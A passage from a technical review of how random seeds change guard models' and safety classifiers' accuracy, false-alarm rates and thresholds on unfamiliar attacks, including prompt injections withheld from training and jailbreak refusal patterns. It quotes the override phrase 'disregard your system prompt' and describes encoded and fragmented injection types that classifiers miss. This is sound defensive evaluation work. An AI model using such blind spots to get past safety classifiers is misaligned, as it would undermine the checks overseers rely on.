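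Longer training would not help here, because the gradient contains no information about d. Adding training prompts in which intent and wording differ would help, because the two gradients would no longer be equal. With only a few such prompts, however, d moves slowly, and a short fine-tuning run may end before it has changed much. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each update, also pulls d towards zero. But at fine-tuning settings such as a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 updates shrink d by only about 0.2%.

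The example shows why training does not correct such a difference, but not how large the difference will be in a real guard, because the spread of d was an assumption. In a deep network, data order and dropout also move the weights in directions that the training data do not constrain. A real guard has many partly overlapping features, so a bad seed usually lowers its accuracy rather than completely reversing its predictions.

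A real linear model from medical genomics behaves similarly. Many genetic variants are strongly correlated, so researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each to predict a trait. D'Amour and colleagues used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each cluster, a choice analogous to the random seed. The predictors did about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between their performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

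With two features, the training data leave only one direction unconstrained. Large networks have many such directions, and different seeds can leave different weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues analysed this mathematically for networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. Two of these networks with different first layers have practically the same error on familiar data, but for either network there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. An attacker who searches one checkpoint of a guard for weaknesses may therefore find some that its replicates lack.

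### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar split in a language task. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the head's initial weights and the data order. On familiar sentence pairs, all 100 runs were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, so none had the training failure that vanishing gradients cause. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

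McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. This usually works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The runs that scored 0% labeled every swapped sentence as implied.

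The runs were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. On the sixth, where all the words overlap but the correct answer is no, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The training data evidently determined most of what the models learned about sentence structure, but not how they handled this category, probably because word overlap and real implication occur together in most of MNLI, as wording and intent do in the linear example. A guard model could likewise be stable across seeds on several unfamiliar types of attack and very unstable on another, so an average over all of them might hide the instability.

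McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally attractive end points. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same models by examining the loss surface, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. They took the weights θ_A and θ_B of two runs and mixed them in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

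Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on familiar data at each mixture of two runs. If the loss rises well above the losses of the two original runs, a barrier separates them. The researchers found little or no barrier between two runs that both relied on word overlap, or between two that both did better on the overlap pairs. The barrier was large between a run of one kind and a run of the other, so the runs had settled in at least two separate basins of the loss surface.

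The linear example has no such barriers. Any mixture of two solutions with S = 4 also has S = 4, so the loss on familiar data is constant along the line between them. In BERT, the seed leads a run into one basin or another, and most runs stay there. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and followed the runs through training. Runs near the edge of the shortcut basin sometimes drifted into the other basin late in training, but those near its centre settled further into it. Although longer training rescues many failed runs, it would not have helped the ones near the centre.

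Runs in the larger basin did better on the word-overlap pairs than runs in the smaller one, but they were more prone to a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the artist slept. Choosing a seed by its score on one unfamiliar test can therefore produce a model that does poorly on another. The two groups also differed slightly in their accuracy on familiar data.

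In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where in the network the runs differ. They took the ten runs that did best on the overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and built hybrids with the lower layers of one run and the upper layers of another. When both runs came from the same group, the hybrids worked almost as well as the originals on familiar data, regardless of where the layers were joined. Hybrids across the two groups also worked when the layers were joined low in the network, but they lost considerable accuracy when more than three quarters of the layers came from the run that supplied the lower layers. The runs seem to share their general knowledge of language and to differ in how the last few layers use it.

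Both the barriers and the hybrids can be detected using only familiar data, even though the runs have nearly the same accuracy on those data. A developer with several replicates could use either method to check whether the replicates have learned different rules, but would still need unfamiliar test data to find out which rule is better.

### The pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed

All 100 of McCoy's runs began with the same published version of BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) point out that results from one pretrained model may not hold for others produced by the same procedure. They pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds and released all 25 versions. In one test, they froze each version's weights and trained five small classifiers on top of it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across versions, at 62.6 ± 1.2%,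 but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias for each occupation and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, mostly because of the pretraining seed.

D'Amour and colleagues varied both seeds. They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on one familiar test set was between 83.4% and 84.4% for all 100 runs. They then applied twelve stress tests, including HANS and sets of sentences with spelling errors, negations or irrelevant additions. For each test they report an F statistic, which compares the variance between pretrained versions with the variance among runs of the same version. With 20 runs per version, F converts into an estimate of the share of variance that comes from the pretraining seed:

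share = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

On HANS, F was 4.95, which means the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance. The highest F was 25.1, on one of the spelling tests, which gives 55%. The fine-tuning seed therefore accounts for between 45% and 84% of the variance, depending on which of the twelve tests is used. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretrained versions, but they show that neither seed has a negligible effect.

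*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* attributes much more of the variation to pretraining. Its 278 small models were pretrained on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned on a new kind of geometry question. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test questions did. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although all the models had similar pretraining losses. The pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variation among seven models, but these were chosen to cover the whole range of results, which tends to inflate the share. In a random sample of 43 models, the share was 74%.

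The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models with middling results. One of these scored from 9% to 31% depending on the order of the fine-tuning data, while the weakest models stayed at or below 10% under every order. The study traced the difference to the models' internal representations. Training a weak model to imitate a strong one's activations raised its later accuracy to about 28%, but training it to imitate the strong model's outputs left it at 7%. These results come mainly from small models in an artificial world, so the percentages may not carry over to guard models. It is still plausible that pretraining can make a good rule easy or nearly impossible for a guard model to learn, and that the fine-tuning seed has most influence between those extremes.

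*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) compared 150 safety-trained language models with a billion weights each. These models answer or refuse requests rather than label them as classifiers do, so the results bear on guard models only by analogy. The study used three pretraining seeds for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The resulting 75 base models each went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

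Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts and recorded how often the model did not refuse. They correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models. Because 20 responses give only a noisy estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they divided the correlation by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's rates agree between two halves of its own responses, adjusted because each half contains only 10 of the 20 responses.

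| What differs between the two models | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training data only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run, with the same data and seed | 0.844 |
| Pretraining seed, with the same data | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model refused therefore depended heavily on its pretraining run and very little on the order of its safety training. The 0.844 figure comes from pretraining one model two more times with its original seed on different hardware. Rounding differences apparently grew so much during training that reusing the seed had almost the same effect as choosing a new one.

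The result was different for how often a model failed to refuse on average. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19% (interval 11% to 37%). Among models with the same pretraining data, the safety-training seed's share would be 19 / (32 + 19), or about 37%. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.984, because a correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift. If one model's rate were five points higher than another's on every prompt, the two would correlate perfectly, but their averages would differ by five points. The equivalent in a guard model would be a seed that raises or lowers all the scores together and hardly changes their ranking.

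The near-perfect correlation is compatible with McCoy's range of 0% to 66.2% because the studies measured different things, although the runs in both shared their pretrained weights. McCoy's figure is for one construction whose correct handling the training data did not determine, and the same runs were consistent on most of HANS. The safety training in Chang's study included many examples of jailbreaks, so the general types of test prompt were less unfamiliar, even though the researchers removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data. Chang's models also kept their original output layer, whereas each of McCoy's runs started with a new, random one. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that seeds matter little for the pattern of refusals after broad safety training, but weak evidence about a guard facing a type of attack absent from its training data.

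Hate-speech detection is closer to what guard models do. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of five of the MultiBERTs and trained a classification head on each with three seeds, which made 15 classifiers per dataset. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, shown here on a 100-point scale.

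| Dataset | Training examples | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 6,077 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 5.6 |
| OLID | 9,930 | 64.7 | 73.1 | 8.4 |
| Hatexplain | 11,303 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 5.0 |
| Davidson | 13,940 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 4.7 |
| Dynabench | 23,143 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 3.5 |
| Founta | 33,293 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 1.6 |
| Toxigen | 141,159 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 0.4 |

On OLID, the lowest and highest scores came from the same head seed, so changing only the pretrained model moved the result by 8.4 points. Freezing the pretrained model makes a large difference like this more likely, because full fine-tuning could change some of what results from the pretraining seed. With one exception, the range of scores narrows as the training set grows. This is probably because the seed has less effect when there is more training data, although the larger datasets also have larger test sets, which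 make each score less noisy.

Masud and colleagues recommend averaging results over more than one seed. All their scores come from test data that match the training data, where runs with different seeds usually agree most. Even there, the choice of seeds changed the result by more than three points on five of the seven datasets.

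## How large the differences are in safety classifiers

Masud and colleagues measured the effect of the seed on familiar hate-speech data. Few studies of safety classifiers measure it on unfamiliar inputs, and their results vary widely. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.15 points in one case and 10.9 in another. Scores below are on a 100-point scale unless otherwise stated.

### Prompt injections of types absent from training

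The largest differences come from Akhi's study of prompt injections, which uses a synthetic dataset designed to remove two common shortcuts, judging a prompt by the position of an instruction and judging it by typical attack words. Most of the 5,441 prompts consist of a task, such as summarising or translating, followed by a short quoted document, with an additional instruction either inside the document or after it. The instruction can be an attack or a harmless request in both positions, so a rule based only on position classifies just 54.4% of these prompts correctly. Many harmless prompts also contain typical attack words such as "ignore" and "override".

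Akhi's three runs all got perfect scores on familiar prompts, so that test could not reveal any differences between them. The test was very easy because 70.1% of its prompts begin with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On the harder test, which used three attack types withheld from training, accuracy averaged 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, or about 41 of the 1,229 prompts.

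Akhi's repeat set of three runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, shows where the errors occur.

| Type of prompt | Number | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: encoded text (withheld) | 300 | 18.2% |
| Attack: split into fragments (withheld) | 180 | 88.1% |
| Attack: other languages (withheld) | 8 | 75.0% |
| Attack: inside a document | 190 | 100.0% |
| Attack: after a document | 133 | 100.0% |
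| Harmless: instruction that belongs to the document | 161 | 78.5% |
| Harmless: all other types | 257 | 100.0% |

Accuracy on 580 of the prompts averaged 100.0% over three runs, which means that no run made a mistake on them and they contributed nothing to the spread. All of the spread came from the other 649 prompts, which were the three withheld attack types and one type of harmless prompt, such as a note in a document asking a colleague to correct a due date. False alarms on that harmless type also vary. The repeat set averaged about 35 false alarms among the 418 harmless prompts, compared with 24 in the first set, although the two sets had almost the same accuracy.

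Two smaller versions of DeBERTa varied about three times as much. Accuracy was 73.2 ± 10.9% for the small version and 80.4 ± 10.2% for xsmall, the smallest. A standard deviation of 10.2 across three runs means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart, nearly as much as ProtectAI's lead over the full-size model. Xsmall has the highest mean of the three DeBERTa models, but three other seeds could easily change that order.

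Akhi then added a few examples of encoded and fragmented attacks to the training set and tested on the rest and all the harmless prompts. Without any added examples, accuracy was 66.7 ± 4.5%. With 24, which is less than 1% of the training set, it was 96.5 ± 3.6%. With 48 it was 95.7 ± 1.4%, and with 120 it was 95.5 ± 2.2%. Adding 24 examples removed most of the errors but not much of the spread, leaving a standard deviation as large as the average error rate. Part of this spread may come from the choice of examples, because the 24 differed between seeds.

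The improvement did not depend on repeating phrases from the 24 examples. When Akhi built the attacks from introductory phrases, encodings and variable names that those examples did not contain, accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. Every run caught every attack, so any remaining difference between these runs must be in their false alarms.

Training with the 24 examples also made the classifier mislabel more harmless prompts. On 200 new prompts with unfamiliar structures, half of them harmless, it caught 96.0% of encoded attacks, up from 23.3%, but correctly labelled only 9.3% of harmless encoded prompts, down from 92.0%. For harmless prompts split into fragments, the share labelled correctly fell from 76.7% to 35.3%. The training set contained no harmless prompts in these forms, so nothing in it separated a prompt's form from its intent. Akhi's coverage result is therefore strong evidence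 that a few examples can teach a classifier to flag a new form, but much weaker evidence that they teach it to recognise attacks.

### Hate speech from other datasets

*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026) lists the score of every run, which few studies do. Muhamad and Sari trained BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on abusive language, to detect hate speech that a post implies but doesn't state. Their training method adds a second loss that moves the vector of a hateful post towards the vector of a sentence stating what the post implies.

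Muhamad and Sari trained each classifier on one of two datasets, the tweets in IHC or the Reddit posts in SBIC. They then tested it on that dataset, the other one, and DynaHate, which people wrote with a model in the loop to make it difficult. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of macro F1 over four seeds.

| Model and training data | Same dataset | Other dataset (SBIC or IHC) | DynaHate |
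|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IHC | 78.3 ± 0.25 | 61.4 ± 1.19 | 59.2 ± 0.36 |
| HateBERT, IHC | 76.4 ± 0.49 | 65.0 ± 1.48 | 60.8 ± 0.35 |
| BERT, SBIC | 84.1 ± 0.22 | 61.8 ± 1.95 | 62.0 ± 0.24 |
| HateBERT, SBIC | 84.4 ± 0.35 | 60.6 ± 2.43 | 60.4 ± 1.80 |

When classifiers were trained on IHC and tested on SBIC, or the reverse, the standard deviation across seeds was three to nine times as large as on familiar data. On DynaHate, it barely rose in two of the four cases and fell in a third, even though mean scores dropped about as far as they did between IHC and SBIC. In the fourth case, HateBERT trained on SBIC, the standard deviation on DynaHate was more than seven times that of BERT trained on the same data.

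Muhamad and Sari describe the results as stable overall but note that transfer from SBIC to IHC is more sensitive to the seed. In that transfer, HateBERT's four runs scored 62.7, 58.4, 58.6 and 62.8. On familiar data the same runs scored 84.7, 84.5, 84.5 and 83.9, so the run with the lowest familiar score did best on IHC. A researcher who trained only once would have reported either about 58.5 or about 62.8, and could not have seen this difference from the familiar score.

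### Unequal errors within a familiar test set

The seed can also change which groups of inputs a classifier gets wrong, even when the overall score stays the same. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 pretrained models to detect toxic comments, with 11 seeds for each. The models had between 12 million and 400 million weights, so they are small by current standards. For each run they compared texts that mention a topic, such as religion, with texts that do not:

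gap = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₀|, |FPR₁ − FPR₀|)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The subscript 1 stands for texts that mention the topic and 0 for the rest. A gap of zero means both groups have the same error rates.

Every run of DeBERTa-large had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless texts) between 79% and 80% on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab. But the gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points across seeds. If the 30-point gap reflects false alarms, one seed produced a classifier whose false positive rate differed by 30 points between posts that mention religion and posts that do not. Several other models had gaps that varied by 15 points or more.

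On Jigsaw, a much larger set of comments on news articles, the gap varied by up to 5 points. Jigsaw's test set has 3,316 comments that mention religion and HateXplain's has 468, so a few changed labels shift HateXplain's rates much more. Jigsaw also has 94 times as many training examples, which could also explain why its gap varied less, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Baldini and colleagues tested only on texts from the same source as their training data, so they did not measure a distribution shift. Their result is still relevant to guard models, because a type of attack that is rare in the training data is also a subgroup whose errors barely affect the overall score.

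### Guard models that hardly vary

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a guard model can be stable on unfamiliar data. Its guard model, LR-GUARD, is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA. An earlier guard model, the teacher, writes out the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD learns to carry out these steps in 32 internal vectors instead of text, then gives a verdict and lists the words that make the prompt unsafe.

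A separate version of the classifier was trained on each of three datasets of prompts, with three seeds per dataset, and every version was tested on all three datasets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of F1 for the unsafe class.

| Training data | Test: Aegis 2.0 | Test: WildGuardMix | Test: ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.00 ± 0.55 | 82.91 ± 0.62 | 70.38 ± 0.53 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.28 ± 0.15 | 88.87 ± 0.19 | 69.25 ± 1.05 |
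| ToxicChat | 79.36 ± 0.51 | 73.80 ± 0.54 | 83.69 ± 0.42 |

When the training and test sets come from the same dataset, the standard deviation across seeds is between 0.19 and 0.55 points. In five of the six transfers to another dataset, the range is nearly the same, at 0.15 to 0.62 points. The only clear increase occurs when the classifier trained on WildGuardMix is tested on ToxicChat, where the standard deviation is 5.5 times its value on familiar data but still only about one point. The classifier trained on Aegis scored almost 18 points lower on ToxicChat than on familiar data, but its scores varied no more across seeds.

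The same checkpoints' performance varied more across the three runs when they listed the words that made a prompt unsafe than when they classified whether it was unsafe. For listing words, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.22 to 0.61 on familiar data and 0.49 to 2.72 on unfamiliar data. The largest value was again for the transfer from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat.

The training method may account for some of the stability. All three runs for a given dataset learned from the same teacher checkpoint and were trained to match its internal vectors and probabilities. If the teacher has an arbitrary bias in how it classifies unfamiliar prompts, all three runs may have copied it. Islam and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, so retraining it with other seeds could reveal a larger spread.

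Some probes are also very stable. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic-regression probes to detect when a language model is hiding information in its output. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of AUROC was at most 0.006 on types of encoding absent from training. As with Fomin's probe, the seed can change little in logistic regression.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that follows a language model's activations as the model writes an answer. Across three language models and two datasets, its AUROC for complete answers was between 0.954 and 0.995. This consistency is weak evidence of how the seed affects performance on unfamiliar inputs, because each detector was trained and tested on answers from the same dataset. Garg and colleagues repeated the detector's training with two more seeds, but they reused the first seed's codebook,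 a set of 800 recurring activation patterns that supplies part of the detector's input. The repeats therefore don't include any variation from learning the codebook.

### Probes that judge whether an answer is correct

The best measurements of how the spread changes with distance from the training data come from a related task, predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbeDrift, a set of tests for probes that make this prediction from the model's activations. These probes do not detect harm, so they are evidence about guard models only by analogy, but their design closely resembles that of the probes developers use as safety classifiers.

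The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. To calculate it, one discards answers in order of the probe's uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, A, is then compared with the areas for random and for perfect ordering:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. A negative score means that the probe tends to discard the better answers first.

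Stacey and colleagues tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained each probe on 1,800 examples from SciQ, from a mixture of other datasets, or only from datasets for a different task, summarisation. One probe used activations from the model's middle layer, and another used activations from its top layer. The table compares results from a single seed with the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

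| Probe | Trained on SciQ | Trained on other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, one seed | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Middle layer, five seeds | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Top layer, one seed | 0.61 | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Top layer, five seeds | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

For both probes, the spread across seeds grows with each step away from SciQ. Results from the single seed would have been misleading for the top-layer probe. They suggest that the probe transfers somewhat from other datasets but orders answers backwards after training on a different task, while the five-seed average is close to random ordering in both cases. After training on a different task, the middle layer's advantage is also about twice as large with the single seed (0.68) as over five seeds (0.31).

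When Stacey and colleagues averaged the middle-layer probe's scores over three sets of questions, the standard deviations across seeds fell from 0.03, 0.07 and 0.10 to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. They take this as support for their main results, which use one seed but average over several datasets. The reduction is about what one would expect if a seed's effect on one dataset were unrelated to its effect on another, because averaging three equally variable scores would then divide the standard deviation by √3, turning 0.10 into 0.058. An average over datasets is a more reliable basis for comparing methods, but the probe's scores on each dataset still vary as much as before.

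The seed also matters for the other meaning of out-of-distribution detection, recognising that an input is unfamiliar. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) retrained image and text classifiers while changing details such as the seed and the split between training and test data. Accuracy on familiar data stayed the same, but the performance of detectors that used the classifiers' internal representations changed, sometimes enough to alter which detection method performed best.

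### The measurements side by side

The next table lists the standard deviations, with Stacey and colleagues' scores multiplied by 100. The ratio is the standard deviation on unfamiliar inputs divided by the one on familiar inputs, for the same model and training recipe. Where a study covers several models or datasets, the table gives the range.

| Study and measure | Seeds | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ratio |
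|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi, full-size model, accuracy | 3 | 0 | 3.3 | undefined |
| Akhi, two smaller models, accuracy | 3 | not reported | 10.2 and 10.9 | – |
| Muhamad and Sari, macro F1 | 4 | 0.22–0.49 | 0.24–2.43 | 0.7–8.9 |
| Islam and colleagues, F1 for verdicts | 3 | 0.19–0.55 | 0.15–1.05 | 0.8–5.5 |
| Islam and colleagues, F1 for unsafe words | 3 | 0.22–0.61 | 0.49–2.72 | 0.8–6.8 |
| Stacey and colleagues, middle layer | 5 | 3 | 7 and 10 | 2.3 and 3.3 |
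| Stacey and colleagues, top layer | 5 | 3 | 12 and 18 | 4 and 6 |
| Stacey and colleagues, middle layer, average of three datasets | 5 | 1 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Revankar and colleagues, AUROC | 3 | not reported | at most 0.6 | – |
| Baldini and colleagues, DeBERTa-large | 11 | range of 1 in balanced accuracy, 19 in the gap for religion | not tested | – |

The measures differ, so the ratios are easier to compare than the standard deviations. The ratios are still uncertain, because most of them rest on three to five runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value with three runs, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. The true standard deviation for Akhi, measured at 3.3 points, could therefore be between 1.7 and 21 points.

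Two estimates of the same standard deviation can also differ by chance. If familiar and unfamiliar scores are treated as independent, the ratio between their standard deviations must exceed about 6.2 with three runs, 3.9 with four and 3.1 with five for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Four of Muhamad and Sari's eight ratios exceed the threshold, as do both ratios for the top-layer probe. All six of Islam and colleagues' ratios for verdicts fall short, including the ratio of 5.5.

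Pooling the variances within each study gives steadier estimates. In Muhamad and Sari's experiments, the pooled standard deviation is 0.34 points on familiar data and 1.45 on unfamiliar data, about four times as large. For LR-GUARD's verdicts, it rises from 0.41 to 0.62, a factor of 1.5. The two studies have almost the same spread on familiar data, so they differ mainly in how much it grows on unfamiliar data.

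### What separates large spreads from small ones

Scores may vary more between seeds when the test data is further from the training data. Stacey and colleagues' results support this, but the other studies fit less well. If the fall in mean score is used to measure distance, its correlation with the spread between seeds is about 0.54 across the 14 transfers tested by Muhamad and Sari and by Islam and colleagues. The fall therefore accounts for less than a third of the variation in spread. For example, BERT trained on SBIC lost about 22 points on both IHC and DynaHate, but its standard deviation was 1.95 on IHC and 0.24 on DynaHate. Scores can drop a lot with little spread if all the runs make the same mistakes.

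The coverage of the training data is an explanation that fits more of the cases. LR-GUARD's three datasets all contain broad collections of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, so training on one and testing on another changes the source and mix of requests more than the kind of attack. Akhi, by contrast, removed whole types of attack from the training data, and the spread between seeds came entirely from those types and one type of harmless prompt. This agrees with the linear example, in which runs differ only where the training data leave the choice open. When Akhi added 48 examples to restore coverage, the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points, but this is weaker support because accuracy also rose to 95.7%, and scores that close to the maximum have less room to vary.

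Test sets built from a few templates can also widen the spread between seeds. Akhi's 300 encoded attacks combine six introductory phrases with five encodings, giving 30 combinations that average ten prompts each. The 180 fragmented attacks come from 20 combinations. If a new seed leads a classifier to recognise one encoding, dozens of its labels may change at once.

A rough calculation suggests that prompts changed together in groups. If the seed affected each prompt independently, and each prompt's chance of a correct label equalled the average for its type, then the number correct in a type with n prompts and a share p of correct labels would have a variance of n·p(1 − p). Adding this up over the types in Akhi's repeat runs gives a variance of about 92, or a standard deviation of 9.6 prompts. That is 0.8 points of accuracy, compared with the measured 2.3. If prompts changed in groups of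 nine or ten, the expected standard deviation would be about three times as large, or 2.4 points. Three runs are too few to confirm such a close match, but the spread of 10 points in the smaller models is even harder to explain unless large groups of prompts changed together.

The 1,229 prompts therefore contain far less independent information than 1,229 unrelated prompts would. A test set with more varied attacks would probably give a smaller standard deviation for the same checkpoints, much as averaging over datasets did for Stacey and colleagues. Both figures would be correct, but the larger one describes the risk from a single family of attacks, while the smaller one describes average performance over many.

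The evidence on model size is weak. Akhi's smaller models varied about three times as much as the full-size one, but with three runs each, a difference this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Akhi also used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all three sizes, so the smaller models may have been less fully trained. LR-GUARD is far larger than any of these encoders and much more stable, but it also differs in its training data, its use of a teacher and its test sets. BERT and HateBERT are the same size, yet their standard deviations on DynaHate were 0.24 and 1.80 after training on SBIC.

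More training data of the same kind did not reduce the spread in Akhi's experiments. Accuracy on the harder test was 76.2 ± 2.1% with a quarter of the training set, 72.0 ± 2.3% with half, and 75.5 ± 3.3% with the full set. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, since more examples of familiar attacks do not show a classifier how to treat encoded ones.

The size of the differences also depends on the measure. AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio depend only on how a classifier ranks its inputs, while accuracy and F1 can also change if a new seed shifts every score. The wide spread in Stacey and colleagues' results shows that the ranking itself can vary considerably. Akhi's figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so some of the 3.3 points may come from shifted scores rather than differences in ranking.

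## How seeds move thresholds and false positive rates

Researchers usually choose a guard model's threshold on validation data, which are labelled prompts from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Unless they set the threshold to stay under a maximum false positive rate, they score these prompts, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F1. They then use that threshold unchanged on test sets or live traffic. A new seed can change the scores, the chosen threshold, or both.

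### Equal rankings, different false alarms

Suppose two runs of the same training recipe score the same ten prompts, and run B gives each prompt odds of harm, p / (1 − p), four times as high as run A does.

| | Scores of harmless prompts | Scores of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Run B | 0.08, 0.17, 0.31, 0.63, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 |

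Both runs rank the prompts in the same order. The harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so both runs have an AUROC of 0.96. But at a threshold of 0.5, run A flags none of the five harmless prompts, while run B flags two, a false positive rate of 40%. Run B also catches every harmful prompt, while run A misses one. Run B makes the same decisions at a threshold of 0.8 as run A does at 0.5, so choosing a threshold for each run separately would remove the difference.

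A seed can rescale the scores by changing when training stops. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes a BERT classifier that detects stigmatising Turkish posts about stuttering. Averaged over three seeds, its validation loss was lowest after 4 of 20 epochs and then rose, while F1 stayed roughly level and peaked after 11. According to the paper, this happened because the scores became more extreme while the predicted labels hardly changed. Each run kept the checkpoint from its own best epoch, so two seeds could stop at different epochs and produce classifiers that are equally accurate but scale their scores differently.

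### When validation data leave the threshold open

If every harmless validation prompt scores below 0.01 and every attack scores above 0.99, every threshold between those values gives a perfect F1. The chosen threshold then depends on how the code breaks ties. Classifiers usually make a few errors on real validation sets, but these may be too few to determine the threshold.

In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa and a smaller encoder, DistilBERT, on 27,093 prompts with five seeds each. For each run, they tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on the same 3,989 validation prompts and kept the one with the highest F1. On familiar test data, F1 was reproducible to within 0.002 across seeds, with a mean of 0.988 for DeBERTa and 0.983 for DistilBERT. But the chosen thresholds varied widely: 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904 for DeBERTa, and 0.112, 0.252, 0.382, 0.610 and 0.664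 for DistilBERT.

Little evidence separates these thresholds. About 2,030 of the validation prompts are attacks, so when F1 is close to 0.99, one more mistake lowers it by only about 0.00025. If a threshold of 0.01 gives two more errors than one of 0.9, the search picks the higher threshold even though F1 differs only in the fourth decimal place. Under another seed, errors on a few different prompts may reverse the choice. A third detector, a logistic regression on word frequencies, reached the same solution under every seed, so its threshold was 0.518 each time.

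### False alarms on security questions

PIDS-Bench also includes 1,472 "hard-benign" prompts, which are about security, system prompts or model behaviour but contain no attack. An example is a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Shire and Kim chose 872 of them by topic from public collections of chats and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. They also disguised some by wrapping them in code, padding them with other text, or adding a prefix that looks like a system instruction. The table gives false positive rates in percent at a threshold of 0.5, with standard deviations over five seeds.

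| Harmless prompts | Logistic regression | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test data | 5.1 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Hard-benign, public sources | 46.2 | 46.1 ± 6.4 | 31.4 ± 5.3 |
| Hard-benign, written for the benchmark | 33.2 | 48.4 ± 7.9 | 48.1 ± 8.6 |
| Hard-benign, all | 40.9 | 47.0 ± 8.2 | 38.3 ± 4.7 |
| Hard-benign, reformatted | 79.2 | 78.3 ± 9.6 | 81.1 ± 6.2 |

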